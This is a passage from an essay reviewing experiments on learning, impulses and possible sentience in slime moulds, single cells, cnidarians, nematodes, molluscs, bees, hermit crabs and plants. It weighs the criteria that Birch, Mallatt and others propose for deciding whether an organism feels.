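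*Physarum* can also anticipate regular events. In 2008 Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues exposed it to three cold, dry spells at regular intervals, and it slowed down each time. They then kept it warm and moist, and many of the slime moulds slowed down when the next cold spell would have come. After this had worn off, a single cold spell could bring the rhythm back. The researchers explained this with a model in which the cell contains many chemical oscillators with different periods, and the cold spells synchronise those whose period matches the interval. This is a useful memory for an interval, but the cold spells came whatever the slime mould did, so again no behaviour was rewarded.

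We can learn more about impulses from its choices between food and danger. Strong light harms *Physarum*, so Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered it foods that differed in quality and in how brightly lit they were. If it preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C. But when they added a third option worse than the other two, its preference between those two changed, as people's preferences often do. An organism that gave each option a fixed value would not do this, so the slime mould seems to compare the available options with each other.

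*Physarum* may manage this without a centre. Where the edge of the cell touches food, it pulses faster and the cell's contents flow that way, and where it touches something harmful, it pulses more slowly. Food and light could therefore compete for the same moving material, which takes much of the body with it. That is closer to an impulse than anything in the guard cells of a leaf. However, *Physarum* can also stretch between two pieces of food and feed on both, so like a plant with roots on two sides, it doesn't have to choose as a donkey between hay and water does. As with *Mimosa*, experimenters should test whether a starved slime mould tolerates more light to reach the same food.

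### Is every cell sentient?

The psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant physiologist František Baluška hold that all these organisms feel. According to their theory, the Cellular Basis of Consciousness, sentience arose with the first cells and every living cell has kept it. The theory has one real attraction, since it does not have to explain how feeling later evolved in the descendants of creatures that had none. But it still has to explain why feeling appeared in the first cells and not in the chemistry that preceded them.

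In *Debunking a myth*, Mallatt and his colleagues object that the theory treats having receptors as conscious perception, and that it assumes a cell's behaviour must be either robotic or conscious, when a cell can adjust flexibly without being conscious. They cite an experiment by Tweedy and colleagues in which social amoebae and cancer cells found their way through mazes. As they moved, the cells broke down the attractant around them, which lowered its concentration ahead and created a gradient they could follow, even round corners. A dead end soon runs out of attractant, while a passage to the source keeps receiving more, so the cells can find the way without foresight.

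The same critics argue that if every cell were conscious, every human cell would be too, yet brain injuries diminish a person's consciousness and the loss of other cells does not. This argument is not decisive, because Reber can reply that a skin cell has its own feelings, which the person can't access and so wouldn't miss. He suggests that the body's cells transferred some of their consciousness to the nervous system while keeping their own. But no observation could count against this answer, and Reber himself calls his framework speculative.

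The critics wrote in 2020 that cells are capable only of non-associative learning, such as habituation, but the work on *Paramecium* and *Stentor* now makes that doubtful. This does not help Reber and Baluška much, because Mallatt and his colleagues also deny that Pavlovian learning requires consciousness. The chemotaxis of *E. coli* best shows what is wrong with the theory. It is adaptive, depends on the recent past and distinguishes better from worse, yet we can explain every step from receptor to motor without assuming a feeling. The behaviour is therefore not evidence that the bacterium feels anything, though this doesn't prove that it feels nothing.

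### Learning without neurons

Habituation is well established in *Stentor* and *Physarum*, neither of which has neurons. Critics who think plants' lack of neurons rules out learning-like changes are therefore wrong. Such changes aren't limited to free-living organisms either. In an interview, *Nikolay Kukushkin discusses his book, 'One Hand Clapping'* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Kukushkin reports that human kidney cells distinguish patterns of stimulation on a scale of minutes, change for days as a result, and turn on the same genes as neurons do when they form memories. His results make it likelier that plant cells can also retain effects of past stimulation, though they don't show that any plant does.

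Habituation in single cells also makes habituation in *Mimosa* less impressive. If a single cell can learn to ignore a tap, the motor cells at the base of each leaflet might do so individually, without the plant as a whole learning anything. An experimenter could test this by tapping only the leaflets on one side of a leaf until they stopped folding, and then tapping those on the other side. If the second side folded as readily as ever, the habituation would be confined to the tapped cells.

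## Which simple animals have rewards and impulses?

*Hydra*, whose nerve net has no centre, habituates much as the single-celled *Stentor* does. *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* recounts Wagner's 1905 finding that *Hydra* stops contracting if something disturbs it often enough. Half a century later, Rushforth and colleagues got the same result and then switched to a light stimulus. The animals contracted again, so they had not simply tired. An animal with neurons does not necessarily learn more than a single cell, but some of *Hydra*'s relatives do.

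### Anemones and jellyfish

Sea anemones and jellyfish are cnidarians, like *Hydra*, and have no central brain. Biologists long doubted that cnidarians could learn by association. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* mentions a single report of such learning, in an anemone, and adds that later work did not replicate it.

Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023), in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, tested whether the starlet sea anemone, which has no eyes but responds to light, can learn to associate light with a shock. A shock of about 6 volts from needles held near the animal makes it pull in its mouth and tentacles. The experimenters divided the anemones into four groups of 36. Over 50 minutes, one group got 20 shocks, each together with a light. Another got the same lights and shocks at separate times, a third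 got only the light and a fourth only the shocks. Ten minutes later, the experimenters switched on the light alone. In the group that had received light and shock together, 72 per cent of the anemones retracted, compared with 30 per cent after separate lights and shocks, 11 per cent after light only and 8 per cent after shocks only. The scorers did not know which group they were watching.

In further experiments, software measured the animals' length on video and counted an animal as retracting only if it shortened by more than a tenth. By this stricter standard, 49 per cent of the 84 paired animals retracted, compared with 24 per cent of the 82 unpaired ones.

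The old *Mimosa* studies often lacked a control like the unpaired group. Without it, the experimenters would have compared 72 per cent with 8 per cent and overestimated the effect of the pairing. The result is good evidence of Pavlovian learning, though a test after ten minutes cannot show how long the memory lasts. The experiment did not test whether anemones learn from punishment, because the shock came whatever the anemone did.

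The Caribbean box jellyfish, *Tripedalia cystophora*, may learn from what it does. It is the size of a fingernail and hunts tiny crustaceans that gather in shafts of light between mangrove roots. Its outer skin is one cell thick, so hitting a root can injure it, and a root that looks faint in murky water may be close. Smithsonian Magazine's *Brainless jellyfish are capable of learning, study suggests* quotes Anders Garm, who studies the species, telling the New York Times that it has to learn the day's water quality and contrast.

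Garm, Jan Bielecki and their colleagues put jellyfish in a round tank with grey stripes on the wall, which looked like distant roots. The animals swam into the wall at first, but within minutes they kept farther away and hit it less often. Garm says in University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023) that they "learn from their mistakes". The team then removed some of the animal's four rhopalia, the small knobs that carry its eyes and generate its swimming rhythm. They showed moving grey bars to each rhopalium and paired them with a weak electrical pulse in place of a bump. According to Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain*, five training sessions were enough to make it respond to the bars, but bars and pulses given separately had no such effect.

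*Associative learning* (2023), a commentary in the same journal, treats the finding as operant conditioning, which nobody had convincingly demonstrated in a cnidarian. The bump did depend on where the jellyfish swam, but the isolated rhopalium received the pulse whatever signals it produced, so Pavlovian learning is enough to explain that part of the study. It might also explain the swimming, because once faint bars predict a bump, they could trigger the same turn that dark bars trigger without training. An experiment could test this by tapping a jellyfish every time it turned away from the bars and never when it swam straight on. If the jellyfish learns from the outcomes of its actions, it should stop turning, but if it has only learned that the bars predict a bump, each tap should make it turn more readily.

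A box jellyfish also moves as a whole. *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* describes how it responds to an obstacle by pulsing faster and delaying the contraction on the nearest side, which turns the entire animal away. *Setting the Pace* explains that nerve nets and a ring nerve link the four rhopalia, and that no single centre controls them. An animal can therefore commit its whole body to one action without a brain. The learning experiment did not vary hunger, so it does not show whether the turn competes with an impulse to feed. A useful next test would be whether a starved jellyfish swims closer to the roots.

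### A hungry worm and a ring of sugar

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers know how they connect. In *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans*, Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016) placed ten worms in the middle of a ring of concentrated fructose, one centimetre across. The sugar draws water out of a worm and can kill it. They put two drops of diacetyl, which smells of food, outside the ring and counted how many worms had left after 15 minutes.

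A food odour, diacetyl, raised the share of fed worms that crossed a ring made with 2 moles of fructose per litre from about 30 per cent to 80 per cent. Mutants that could not smell diacetyl did not respond to drops of it. At 3 moles per litre, almost no fed worms crossed the ring, even with the odour. Going without food for fifteen minutes made no difference, but about half of the worms crossed the stronger ring after an hour without food, and more crossed it after five hours.

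Ghosh and colleagues traced the effect of the first hour of hunger to a few cells. One pair of neurons, ASH, detects the sugar, and another, AWA, detects the odour. Signals from both pairs reach a third pair, RIM, through intermediate neurons, and the sugar excites RIM while the odour inhibits it. RIM releases tyramine, a chemical that spreads to ASH and makes it more sensitive to sugar, which excites RIM further. A computer model of the circuit suggests that the tyramine builds up and fades over minutes. Hunger makes RIM less active, which weakens this loop, so the same ring repels the worm less.

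The experimenters tested each step separately. Well-fed mutants that lacked tyramine, or its receptor on ASH, readily crossed the strong ring. When the experimenters silenced RIM in well-fed worms, about half crossed, and an hour without food did not raise that proportion. Hungry worms on a plate with added tyramine stayed inside the ring, as well-fed worms do. After five hours without food, an unknown mechanism also contributes.

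The worm meets the conditions of the working test for impulses better than any plant does. Its tendency to cross the ring grows with hunger, even when the ring and the odour stay the same. Restlessness does not explain this, because an hour's hunger did not make normal worms cross the strong ring when there was no odour. The tendency competes with avoidance, since worms are more likely to cross when there is more odour and less likely when there is more sugar. The worm can also hold the tendency back when something else matters more. *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* reports that harmful bacteria in the gut cancel the effect of hunger. A worm can't crawl forwards and backwards at once, so whichever tendency wins controls its whole body.

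This is the clearest minimal case of an impulse because experimenters have varied the need, the attraction and the danger separately and know much about what connects them. In *Mimosa*, they have shown only that hunger changes how some leaflets respond.

Other chemical signals make the worm's behaviour depend on its needs. *Antagonistic regulation of salt and sugar chemotaxis plasticity* notes that insulin-like signals from the gut make hungry worms more likely to cross a barrier. Food-deprived worms avoid a certain pheromone from other worms, but not when it is mixed with food extract, and *Serotonergic Signaling Governs Caenorhabditis elegans Sensory Response to Conflicting Chemosensory Stimuli* finds that this change requires serotonin. Carbon dioxide has no fixed valence for a worm, in the functional sense, because Rengarajan, Yankura and colleagues (2019) showed in *Feeding state sculpts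 a circuit for sensory valence in Caenorhabditis elegans* that it attracts or repels a worm depending on how recently the worm has fed.

A readiness to act should also outlast the event that started it. On a patch of bacteria, the worm alternates between roaming, when it crawls quickly over a wide area, and dwelling, when it stays in one place and feeds. In 2013 Steven Flavell and colleagues reported that serotonin prolongs dwelling and that a small protein called PDF prolongs roaming. *Feast or Forage*, an article in Neuroscience News, describes later work at MIT that found a few neurons can sustain either state for a long time and still let the worm switch when conditions change.

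The evidence for reward is weaker. *C. elegans* initially prefers the smell of a harmful bacterium to that of its usual laboratory food, but learns to avoid that smell after exposure to the bacterium. The worm learns from a bad outcome, but it links the outcome to a smell rather than to its own action. On this evidence, it is clearer that the worm has impulses than that it has operant learning, the opposite of what we would expect from Bach's ladder.

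### Sea slugs that bite for a reward

Slugs and snails may be the simplest animals with well-established operant learning, in which an animal does something more or less often because of what followed it before. In experiments reviewed in *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024), the sea slug *Aplysia*, which has between 10,000 and 20,000 neurons, bit more often when biting brought a reward. Pond snails come to the surface to breathe when their water is short of oxygen, but they do so less often if experimenters punish them for it.

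Björn Brembs and colleagues then obtained the same kind of learning in a cluster of nerve cells cut out of *Aplysia*, and even in single neurons from the cluster, which fired more often after a reward signal. This fits what Bielecki suggests in Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn*, that learning may be a basic property of nerve cells or of very small circuits. An organism would therefore not need anything like a brain to have a reinforcement signal, so plants' lack of a brain is no reason to stop looking for one in them. But finding one would be weaker evidence of feeling than it might seem, and Birch does not count operant learning this simple as evidence of feeling.

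Slugs and snails can also remain more sensitive in general after a shock, and respond differently to stimuli that had nothing to do with the shock. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, calls such states "mood-like" and thinks they may be a very faint version of what happens when an injury affects everything an animal does.

### Bees that put up with heat

Many entomologists used to doubt that insects feel pain, partly because some insects carry on with what they are doing when badly injured. Caterpillars keep eating while parasites bore into them, and male mantids keep mating while the female eats them. The insect physiologist Vincent Wigglesworth thought heat would be a better test than wounds.

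In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between feeders holding sugar solutions of different strengths. Some feeders were on hot pads, which the bees generally avoided, but less so when the hot feeders held a sweeter solution than the cool ones. The bees relied on what they had learned about the feeders, not on the heat or sugar they were sensing at the time. Godfrey-Smith quotes this finding, which sets the study apart from earlier work on invertebrates. The bees chose before touching the heat or the sugar, unlike a worm at the edge of the ring, which senses both the danger and the food.

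The bee might still not weigh heat against sugar when it chooses. It could instead remember a single score for each feeder from earlier visits and fly to the one with the higher score. Suppose that strong sugar is worth 4 to it, weak sugar 1, and heat −2. The hot feeder with strong sugar would then score 2, and the cool feeder with weak sugar 1. An experimenter could test this by letting the bee drink until it valued sugar half as much. If the bee remembers heat and sugar separately, the hot feeder is now worth 2 − 2 = 0 and the cool one 0.5, so it should switch to the cool feeder at once. If it remembers only the combined scores, they halve to 1 and 0.5, and it should prefer the hot feeder until further visits change the scores. In both cases, the bee has learned from good and bad outcomes.

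Bees also learn new actions for sugar, including pulling strings, rolling balls and opening puzzle boxes, and they quickly adjust when experimenters reverse which stimulus brings the reward. Rewards can also affect how bees respond to other things. In the standard experiment, a bee learns that one colour means sugar and another means something unpleasant, and then sees a colour in between. Honeybees that have just been shaken tend to respond to an ambiguous stimulus as if it meant something unpleasant, while bumblebees that have had an unexpected drop of sugar tend to respond as if it meant a reward. Birch thinks results like these make it more likely that insects feel moods, but he acknowledges that the bias might occur without any feeling.

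### Hermit crabs that give up their shells

A hermit crab lives in an empty snail shell and prefers some kinds to others. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Crabs in less preferred shells left at weaker shocks than crabs in preferred ones. Some crabs stayed inside despite the shock, but when offered another shell later, they approached it sooner than crabs that had received no shock. *Discrimination between nociceptive reflexes and more complex responses consistent with pain* (2019) treats lasting changes in motivation like this as one sign that distinguishes possible pain from nociception.

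The crab is wearing its shell and may be able to feel the shell's weight and fit throughout, so a preferred shell could simply make the crab less responsive to shock, much as hunger makes the worm less responsive to sugar. This seems to weaken Birch's argument that the crab must represent the shell's value because it is weighing what it stands to lose. The bees are better evidence of weighing options in advance.

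The worm experiment changed how badly the animal needed something, but the trade-off tests in these two studies did not, which leaves a gap in their evidence for impulses. Gibbons varied the sugar and the heat, and Elwood and Appel varied the shell and the shock. A worker bumblebee also carries much of the sugar it collects back to the nest, so the need may be the colony's as much as its own. These experiments were not designed to show that bees and crabs get hungry, though nobody seriously doubts that they do.

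### Where plants differ

The table compares plants with the animals in these experiments. "Not tested" means only that these particular experiments did not test it.

| | Plants | Anemones and jellyfish | *C. elegans* | Sea slugs and pond snails | Bees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that one thing predicts another | no convincing evidence | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Changing an action because of its outcome | no evidence | perhaps, in jellyfish | not tested | yes | yes |
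| Acting differently when a need is greater | probably, in *Mimosa* | not tested | yes | yes, when short of oxygen | not tested |
| Choosing one action for the whole body | rarely | yes, in jellyfish | yes | yes | yes |

Simple animals and plants differ most in operant learning. Experimenters have rewarded and punished slugs and bees for particular actions, and those actions became more or less common. There is no comparable result for any plant. This may change, because the test with a swinging pea shoot would be easy to attempt.

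Plants come closer to worms in having lasting states. The priming left by a drought can last several days, far longer than a worm's bouts of roaming or dwelling. But this priming doesn't depend on whether the plant is currently short of water, whereas the worm's readiness to cross the ring depends on its current hunger. A plant equivalent would be a state that grew stronger as the plant became drier, changed several of its responses together, and ended when it got water. The hormone abscisic acid does part of this, so plants and worms differ in degree here.

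Plants and worms differ in how they select actions because their bodies work differently. Godfrey-Smith describes a 2019 study in which evening primroses were played a recording of a flying bee or a similar artificial sound. The flowers vibrated at the same frequencies, and the plants made their nectar sweeter within three minutes. This is useful if a pollinator is near, and the roots and leaves can carry on with what they were doing. A worm that heads for food has to move its whole body towards it. Godfrey-Smith concludes that plants are agents, in that they pursue their own good by tracking their surroundings, but he doubts that they are sentient because he thinks felt experience depends on nervous systems.

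### Does the worm discredit the test?

Researchers who look for pain in crabs and insects often count motivational trade-offs as evidence of it. The worm *C. elegans* makes such a trade-off with a handful of neurons. The philosopher Liz Irvine uses the worm as a contrast case in *Developing Valid Behavioral Indicators of Animal Pain* (2020) and concludes that many behavioural indicators of pain are invalid. If a test for pain is so easy that a worm passes it, perhaps passing it isn't evidence of pain in crabs and bees either.

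Birch replies that trade-offs differ, and that what matters is whether the animal represents risks and opportunities and weighs them ahead of time. He sees no sign of this in a worm that responds to sugar, odour and hunger as they are now. Brown and Birch (2024), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, likewise argue that trade-offs can still be evidence of sentience, but that the worm shows the kind of trade-off and the nerve cells behind it matter. Birch describes the worm's mechanism as a single inhibitory synapse between a neuron that detects the threat and one that registers hunger. Ghosh and colleagues found a slightly different mechanism, in which RIM has no synapse onto ASH and excites it through tyramine. But the loop is still very simple, so the difference doesn't weaken Birch's argument.

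The worm's mechanism looks simple partly because researchers have traced it, which is a harder problem for Birch. Nobody has traced a bee's choice between feeders from cell to cell, and some of it may also turn out to be one state turning down the response to another. Ghosh and colleagues point out that in humans, too, hunger directs attention towards food through chemical signals in the brain. People still feel hungry, so finding a simple mechanism for part of a decision doesn't show that the animal feels nothing.

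We also risk tightening the criterion whenever an animal we think too simple meets it. The plainest form of this criticism doesn't apply to Birch, who says it would not be absurd to regard any animal as sentient and lists nematodes as a priority for further study. Researchers could also test whether worms meet his requirement. They could teach worms that one smell leads to plentiful food behind a sugar barrier and another to a little food with no barrier, then let them choose between the smells where there was no sugar or food to sense. If hungry worms followed the first smell and well-fed worms followed the second, they would be doing much of what the bees do.

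Despite Irvine's objection, the worm's tendency to cross still counts as an impulse, because impulses are defined by what they do and this tendency does those things. If a few pairs of neurons are enough to produce it, then an impulse requires very little. The objection applies to the further claim that an animal with an impulse to eat must also feel hungry.

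## What evidence would show that such a state is felt?

We can't tell from the worm's impulse to eat whether it feels hungry. Similarly, no result on plants, single cells or simple animals shows by itself that the organism feels anything. To conclude that it does, researchers also need a premise that connects function with feeling, and they have to argue for that premise.

The argument has to start from people, because people can say what they feel. In a condition called blindsight, some patients with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their field of view, yet point to a light there far more accurately than they could by guessing. They use visual information without, by their own account, experiencing it. A bee or a pea plant can't report what it feels, if anything, so researchers look for something that goes with feeling in people and check whether other organisms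 have it. The main candidates are a set of pain markers, an advanced form of learning, a certain kind of brain, and a group of abilities that conscious perception makes easier.

### Eight markers of pain

In 2021 Jonathan Birch and colleagues reviewed the evidence of sentience in crustaceans (such as crabs) and cephalopods (such as octopuses) for the British government. The more of their eight criteria an animal met, the more likely they considered it to be sentient. The table applies shortened versions of these criteria to plants.

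| Criterion | Plants |
|---|---|
| Cells that specialise in detecting damage | Not met |
| Brain regions that combine information from different senses | Not met |
| Connections between those cells and those regions | Not met |
| Drugs that act on the nervous system change responses to harm | Met only if the drug can act on something else, as ether does in *Mimosa* |
| Trade-offs that involve weighing harm against reward | Untested: hunger changes how *Mimosa* responds to touch, but this may not involve weighing |
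| Flexible protection of a wound, such as guarding or rubbing it | Not met |
| Learning to associate harm with something neutral, or learning new ways to avoid it | Not met: no convincing evidence |
| Seeking out a painkiller when injured | Untested |

Plants fail three of the criteria because they have no nerves or brains. The other criteria give a fairer comparison. A dog has to locate its sore paw before licking it, whereas the cells beside a cut in a plant can seal it without the rest of the plant having any record of where the cut is.

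The evidence that plants learn is also weak outside the disputed pea experiments. *Debunking a myth* examines a 2018 study in which Latzel and Münzbergová trained wild strawberries to grow into rich soil that was always in the light or always in the shade, then tested them without the extra nutrients. Plants trained in the light grew more mass in lit patches, but not more offshoots. A chemical treatment meant to erase any memory had only one significant effect, the opposite of the one predicted. Even a clear result would have been about food, not harm.

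The best comparison for painkillers is an octopus experiment that Birch describes in his later book. An injured octopus scraped at the wound with its beak, and it learned to avoid the chamber where it had been in that state and to prefer one where it had been under the effects of a local anaesthetic. A botanist could divide a pea plant's roots between two pots, add a little anaesthetic to one, and see whether plants with injured leaves grow more root in that pot than uninjured plants do. The drug might affect the roots of injured plants differently for some other reason, so the experiment would also need injured plants in which the drug could not reach the wound. If those plants also grew more root in the pot with anaesthetic, relief could not be the explanation.

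Arthur Reber, František Baluška and William Miller claim that bacteria fit the criteria "very nicely" once we delete the references to nerves and replace "animal" with "organism". Birch looked at the evidence in a review by Reber and Baluška. The review relied on Jennings's observations of *Stentor*, made more than a century ago, as evidence of avoidance learning in single cells. It cited only a magazine article for decision-making, whose author had playfully credited *E. coli* with free will. Experimenters have since confirmed that *Stentor*, which is not a bacterium, tends to try mild responses before drastic ones, but this is not avoidance learning.

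### Learning as a threshold

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose that what they call unlimited associative learning marks the evolution of consciousness. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of stimuli and new actions, connect events separated in time, and build on what it has already learned. For example, a bird might learn that butterflies with a particular orange and black pattern make it sick, although other orange or black insects do not, and later avoid the bush where those butterflies gather. The sea slug *Aplysia* learns by association, but Birch finds no clear evidence that it can learn in these richer ways.

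Mallatt and his colleagues use a related criterion for emotional feelings. The animal must learn a brand-new behaviour that involves its whole body, such as walking to a lever and pressing it for food. They regard this as double evidence of emotion, because the reward attracts the animal at first and the memory of it motivates the animal later. In their view, all vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods qualify.

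They set the standard this high because of experiments on rats with severed spinal cords. In one, whenever the rat's leg drifted down, a wire on its foot touched salt water and completed a circuit, giving the leg a shock that lifted it again. Over many repetitions the leg stayed up longer, so the part of the cord cut off from the brain had learned to delay the shock. Severed cords can also learn that a mild shock to the leg predicts a shock to the tail. A pea that passed the test with the swinging shoot would have learned one response from one outcome, much as the cord does, so the result would be very weak evidence of feeling.

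The comparison assumes that a severed cord feels nothing. Most researchers accept this, though it is hard to prove. People with severed cords report no feeling in their legs, but the report comes from the brain, which no longer receives signals from that part of the cord. However, anyone who takes the cord's learning as evidence of feeling should draw the same conclusion about the single *Aplysia* neurons that fire more after a reward.

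Monica Gagliano draws the opposite conclusion from associative learning. Taiz and colleagues quote her argument that an organism can form associations only by sorting cues according to an internal system of values, which she describes as one "of feelings and experiences". She is right that a learner must treat some things as better than others, but it can do so using a stored number or the strength of a connection, as the artificial plant did when it learned to grow its roots to the right.

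A learning threshold is also more useful as evidence that an organism feels than as evidence that it doesn't. An animal with a few fixed ways to escape might feel pain and never need to invent another. On present evidence, plants meet neither threshold, so their learning can't be used to argue that they feel, but this doesn't show that they feel nothing.

### The right kind of brain

Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt derived their criteria for consciousness from a survey of the anatomy and behaviour of many kinds of animal. They think that consciousness requires a brain with sensory maps. Neighbouring points on the skin send signals to neighbouring neurons at every stage on the way to the brain, which therefore contains a map of the body's surface. Vision has similar maps, while smell relies on patterns of activity across many receptors. A sufficiently complex brain combines these maps with emotional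 reactions and memories. Only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods meet this standard, so Taiz and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of plant consciousness is "effectively nil".

Andrew Barron and Colin Klein, the philosopher who defends the imperativist view of pain, put more weight on a smaller part of the brain. In vertebrates, the midbrain combines information about the body and its surroundings to guide the whole animal, and in insects the central complex has a similar role. Birch accepts this as a reason to take sentience seriously in all adult insects, because the central complex varies little between species. He does not extend this reasoning to larvae, whose central complex is not fully developed. Barron and Klein do not regard *C. elegans* as conscious.

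No one has found anything comparable in plants. Some plant neurobiologists place a command centre just behind the root tip, but *Debunking a myth* reports that in maize, growth pushes all the cells out of this zone about every 4.7 hours. A stable network could hardly form there. Others suggest that the cross-links between a plant's sugar-carrying vessels work like a network of neurons. Young seedlings lack these links, yet they bend and circle in the ways that defenders of plant consciousness cite as evidence.

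Mallatt and his colleagues also argue that consciousness depends on feedback between the parts of a network, and that botanists have recorded electrical signals travelling forward through plants but no electrical feedback. This argument is less convincing, because the roots and shoots of peas and beans exchange signals in both directions to control how many nodules form on the roots. The researchers set this feedback aside because most of the steps are chemical, but if function is what matters, chemical feedback should count too. The loop is still a poor model for consciousness, because it controls only one thing.

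Gagliano objected in 2019, as Mongabay reported, that scientists risk biased reasoning when they assume that consciousness arises only in brains. She has a point about the logic, because a survey of animals can suggest which brains are enough for consciousness, but not that nothing else would be. The critics' best answer is that we have reason to connect consciousness with certain brains and no comparable reason to connect it with anything in a plant.

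Some theories of consciousness don't mention neurons. *Consciousness and cognition in plants* (Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, 2021) uses five such theories to argue that scientists can investigate consciousness in plants. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that specialised systems for perception, memory, evaluation and movement compete to put information into a central workspace, which then broadcasts the winning information to all of them. The drought hormone abscisic acid reaches many parts of a plant without having to win such a competition, and Birch stresses that not every broadcast makes a workspace.

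In Hakwan Lau's theory, consciousness requires a second system that monitors perception and sorts its signals into those that reflect the outside world, those the organism generated itself, and noise. Feeling pain or pleasure would require similar monitoring of the organism's evaluations. Botanists know of no such monitor in plants. Integrated information theory is more favourable to plant consciousness, because it ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. But applying it properly would require a detailed account of those effects throughout the plant, which nobody has. These theories make plant consciousness conceivable, but so far none has produced a positive result that would persuade someone who doesn't already accept the theory.

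### Abilities that conscious perception makes easier

Birch has also proposed a "theory-light" approach, which does not depend on any complete theory of consciousness. It assumes only that consciously perceiving a stimulus makes some tasks easier. In one such task, a person hears a tone and, a second after it ends, gets a puff of air in the eye. To blink in time, the person has to learn to connect the two across the gap, which in people seems to involve awareness of the tone. The connection is easier to learn when the tone continues until the puff arrives. Conscious perception also seems to help with quickly reversing what one has learned, and with learning a different action for each of several cues. Lina Skora and colleagues found that people failed at a seemingly simple version of this last task when they were not aware of the cues.

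No single ability would show that a state is felt, because an animal might have an unconscious way of doing the same thing. Researchers therefore look for several abilities that disappear together. They can make a stimulus fainter or briefer and test whether the animal loses the more demanding abilities while still reacting in simple ways. That pattern would resemble the difference between conscious and unconscious perception in people. In 2022 Dhruv Grover and colleagues reported that fruit flies can learn about a visual stimulus across a time gap, and that a distraction during the gap disrupts this learning. Learning across a gap also uses a different mechanism from learning without one. These results are encouraging, though the flies did not have to time their response precisely, as people do in blinking experiments.

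Mads Jørgensen Hansen proposed in 2024 that researchers apply this approach to plants. Gagliano's pea experiment would be a natural place to start. Her fan was still running when the light came on, so a harder version would stop the fan an hour before the light. If the peas learned that, the experimenter could reverse what the fan signals, then weaken the air current to see whether both abilities disappeared together while the shoots still bent in the breeze. But researchers have not yet convincingly shown that peas can learn even the original version, so there is no cluster of abilities to look for. This approach has so far given no evidence that plants feel anything, and most of the relevant tests have not been done.

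The approach tests for conscious perception of a stimulus, but the question about plants and other simple organisms is mostly whether anything feels good or bad to them. An organism might feel a dull distress that it doesn't connect with any particular event, and tests of perception would miss it.

All four approaches count against feeling in plants, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Debunking a myth* presents complex learning and detailed brain maps as separate lines of reasoning that pick out the same animals, but large, fast nervous systems support both, so an organism with one will usually have the other. The approaches disagree more about animals near the threshold. Mallatt and his colleagues exclude snails and nematode worms, while Birch leaves both cases open.

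### The case for testing plants, and the replies

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, who make the strongest case for plant sentience, argue that it should be investigated, but write that they are not offering a positive argument that plants are conscious. They reason that if consciousness is a biological adaptation, an organism doesn't lack it merely because it isn't an animal. They also point to abilities that people once expected only of animals. The roots of sea rocket, a beach plant, grow more when the plant shares a pot with unrelated plants than with relatives. *Arabidopsis* makes toxins in response to the vibrations of a chewing caterpillar, but not to those of wind or insect song.

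In 2023 they made the case again in the journal *Animal Sentience*, which published replies from other researchers. In one reply, *Cognition is not evidence of sentience*, the plant biologist Bennett (2023) quotes their conclusion that "there is no reason to assume that they are incapable of sentience too". He objects that this amounts to saying we cannot rule out one thing because another exists. He is undecided about whether plants have something like cognition, and thinks it could arise from many organs each responding locally. But he holds that no amount of evidence for cognition could show sentience, and that we could never know whether plants are sentient.

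Bennett is right about the examples above, since a root could tell relatives from strangers by a chemical without feeling anything about either. But his general claim goes too far. Some cognitive abilities seem to depend on conscious perception in people, so finding them in another organism would be some evidence of feeling. If nothing an organism does could count as evidence, we would also have to ignore the octopus's preference for the chamber with the anaesthetic.

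In another reply, Birch considers the words "decision" and "choice", which botanists often use for the way plants adjust their growth. Animal embryos also adjust their growth to circumstances, and nobody takes this as a sign that they feel. In animals, sentience is a product of development and does not guide it. To count such adjustments as evidence that plants feel, we would have to suppose that sentience guides development in plants.

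A defender could answer that the comparison is unfair, because an embryo adjusts its growth before it has a brain to feel with, whereas an oak keeps growing for centuries after its body has formed. Plants also do much of what animals do by growing instead of moving. So the comparison with embryos can't rule out felt states in plants. But Birch's main point still holds, because the defender still needs evidence that feeling guides the oak's growth, and the flexibility of that growth isn't enough to show it.

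Taiz and colleagues add an argument from evolution. They point out that brains use a lot of energy, and they see no evidence that plants needed consciousness to survive, since plants don't chase prey or run from predators. This is a good reason to expect that plants never evolved anything like a brain. The argument is weaker against consciousness itself, which might need little energy or be a by-product of something useful. We can't say how much energy consciousness would take in a plant without knowing what would produce it.

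Mallatt and his colleagues also ask for behaviour that reaches a goal after the organism has lost contact with it. They describe an experiment in which hunting spiders saw prey from the top of a cylinder, then had to climb down to where they could no longer see it. Clear plastic sealed in the prey's smell. The spiders usually chose the correct one of two winding routes, often two to four times as frequently as the wrong one. The critics say that plants have only followed a trail of stimuli.

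As a counterexample, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo cite the mallow *Lavatera cretica*, whose leaves keep turning overnight towards the coming sunrise for several days without any sun to track. An internal clock and a record of the last direction would be enough to explain this. It is much harder to explain by a clock how the spider chose a route it had never taken. But a robot vacuum cleaner can also plan a route round the furniture, so planning, like the other markers, is not proof of feeling.

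### Emotion without feeling

A newer proposal avoids the problem because it doesn't claim that plants feel. In *Plant emotion revisited*, Forsman and Jussila (2026) argue that plants have an unconscious emotion system, which they call "emotus plantarum". They build on the psychologist James Russell's idea of core affect, a basic bodily state that people experience as more or less pleasant and more or less aroused. They suggest that plants have a similar state but don't experience it, and that it coordinates growth, movement and chemical signals. They think it also explains why plants anticipate and learn, though whether plants learn is still disputed.

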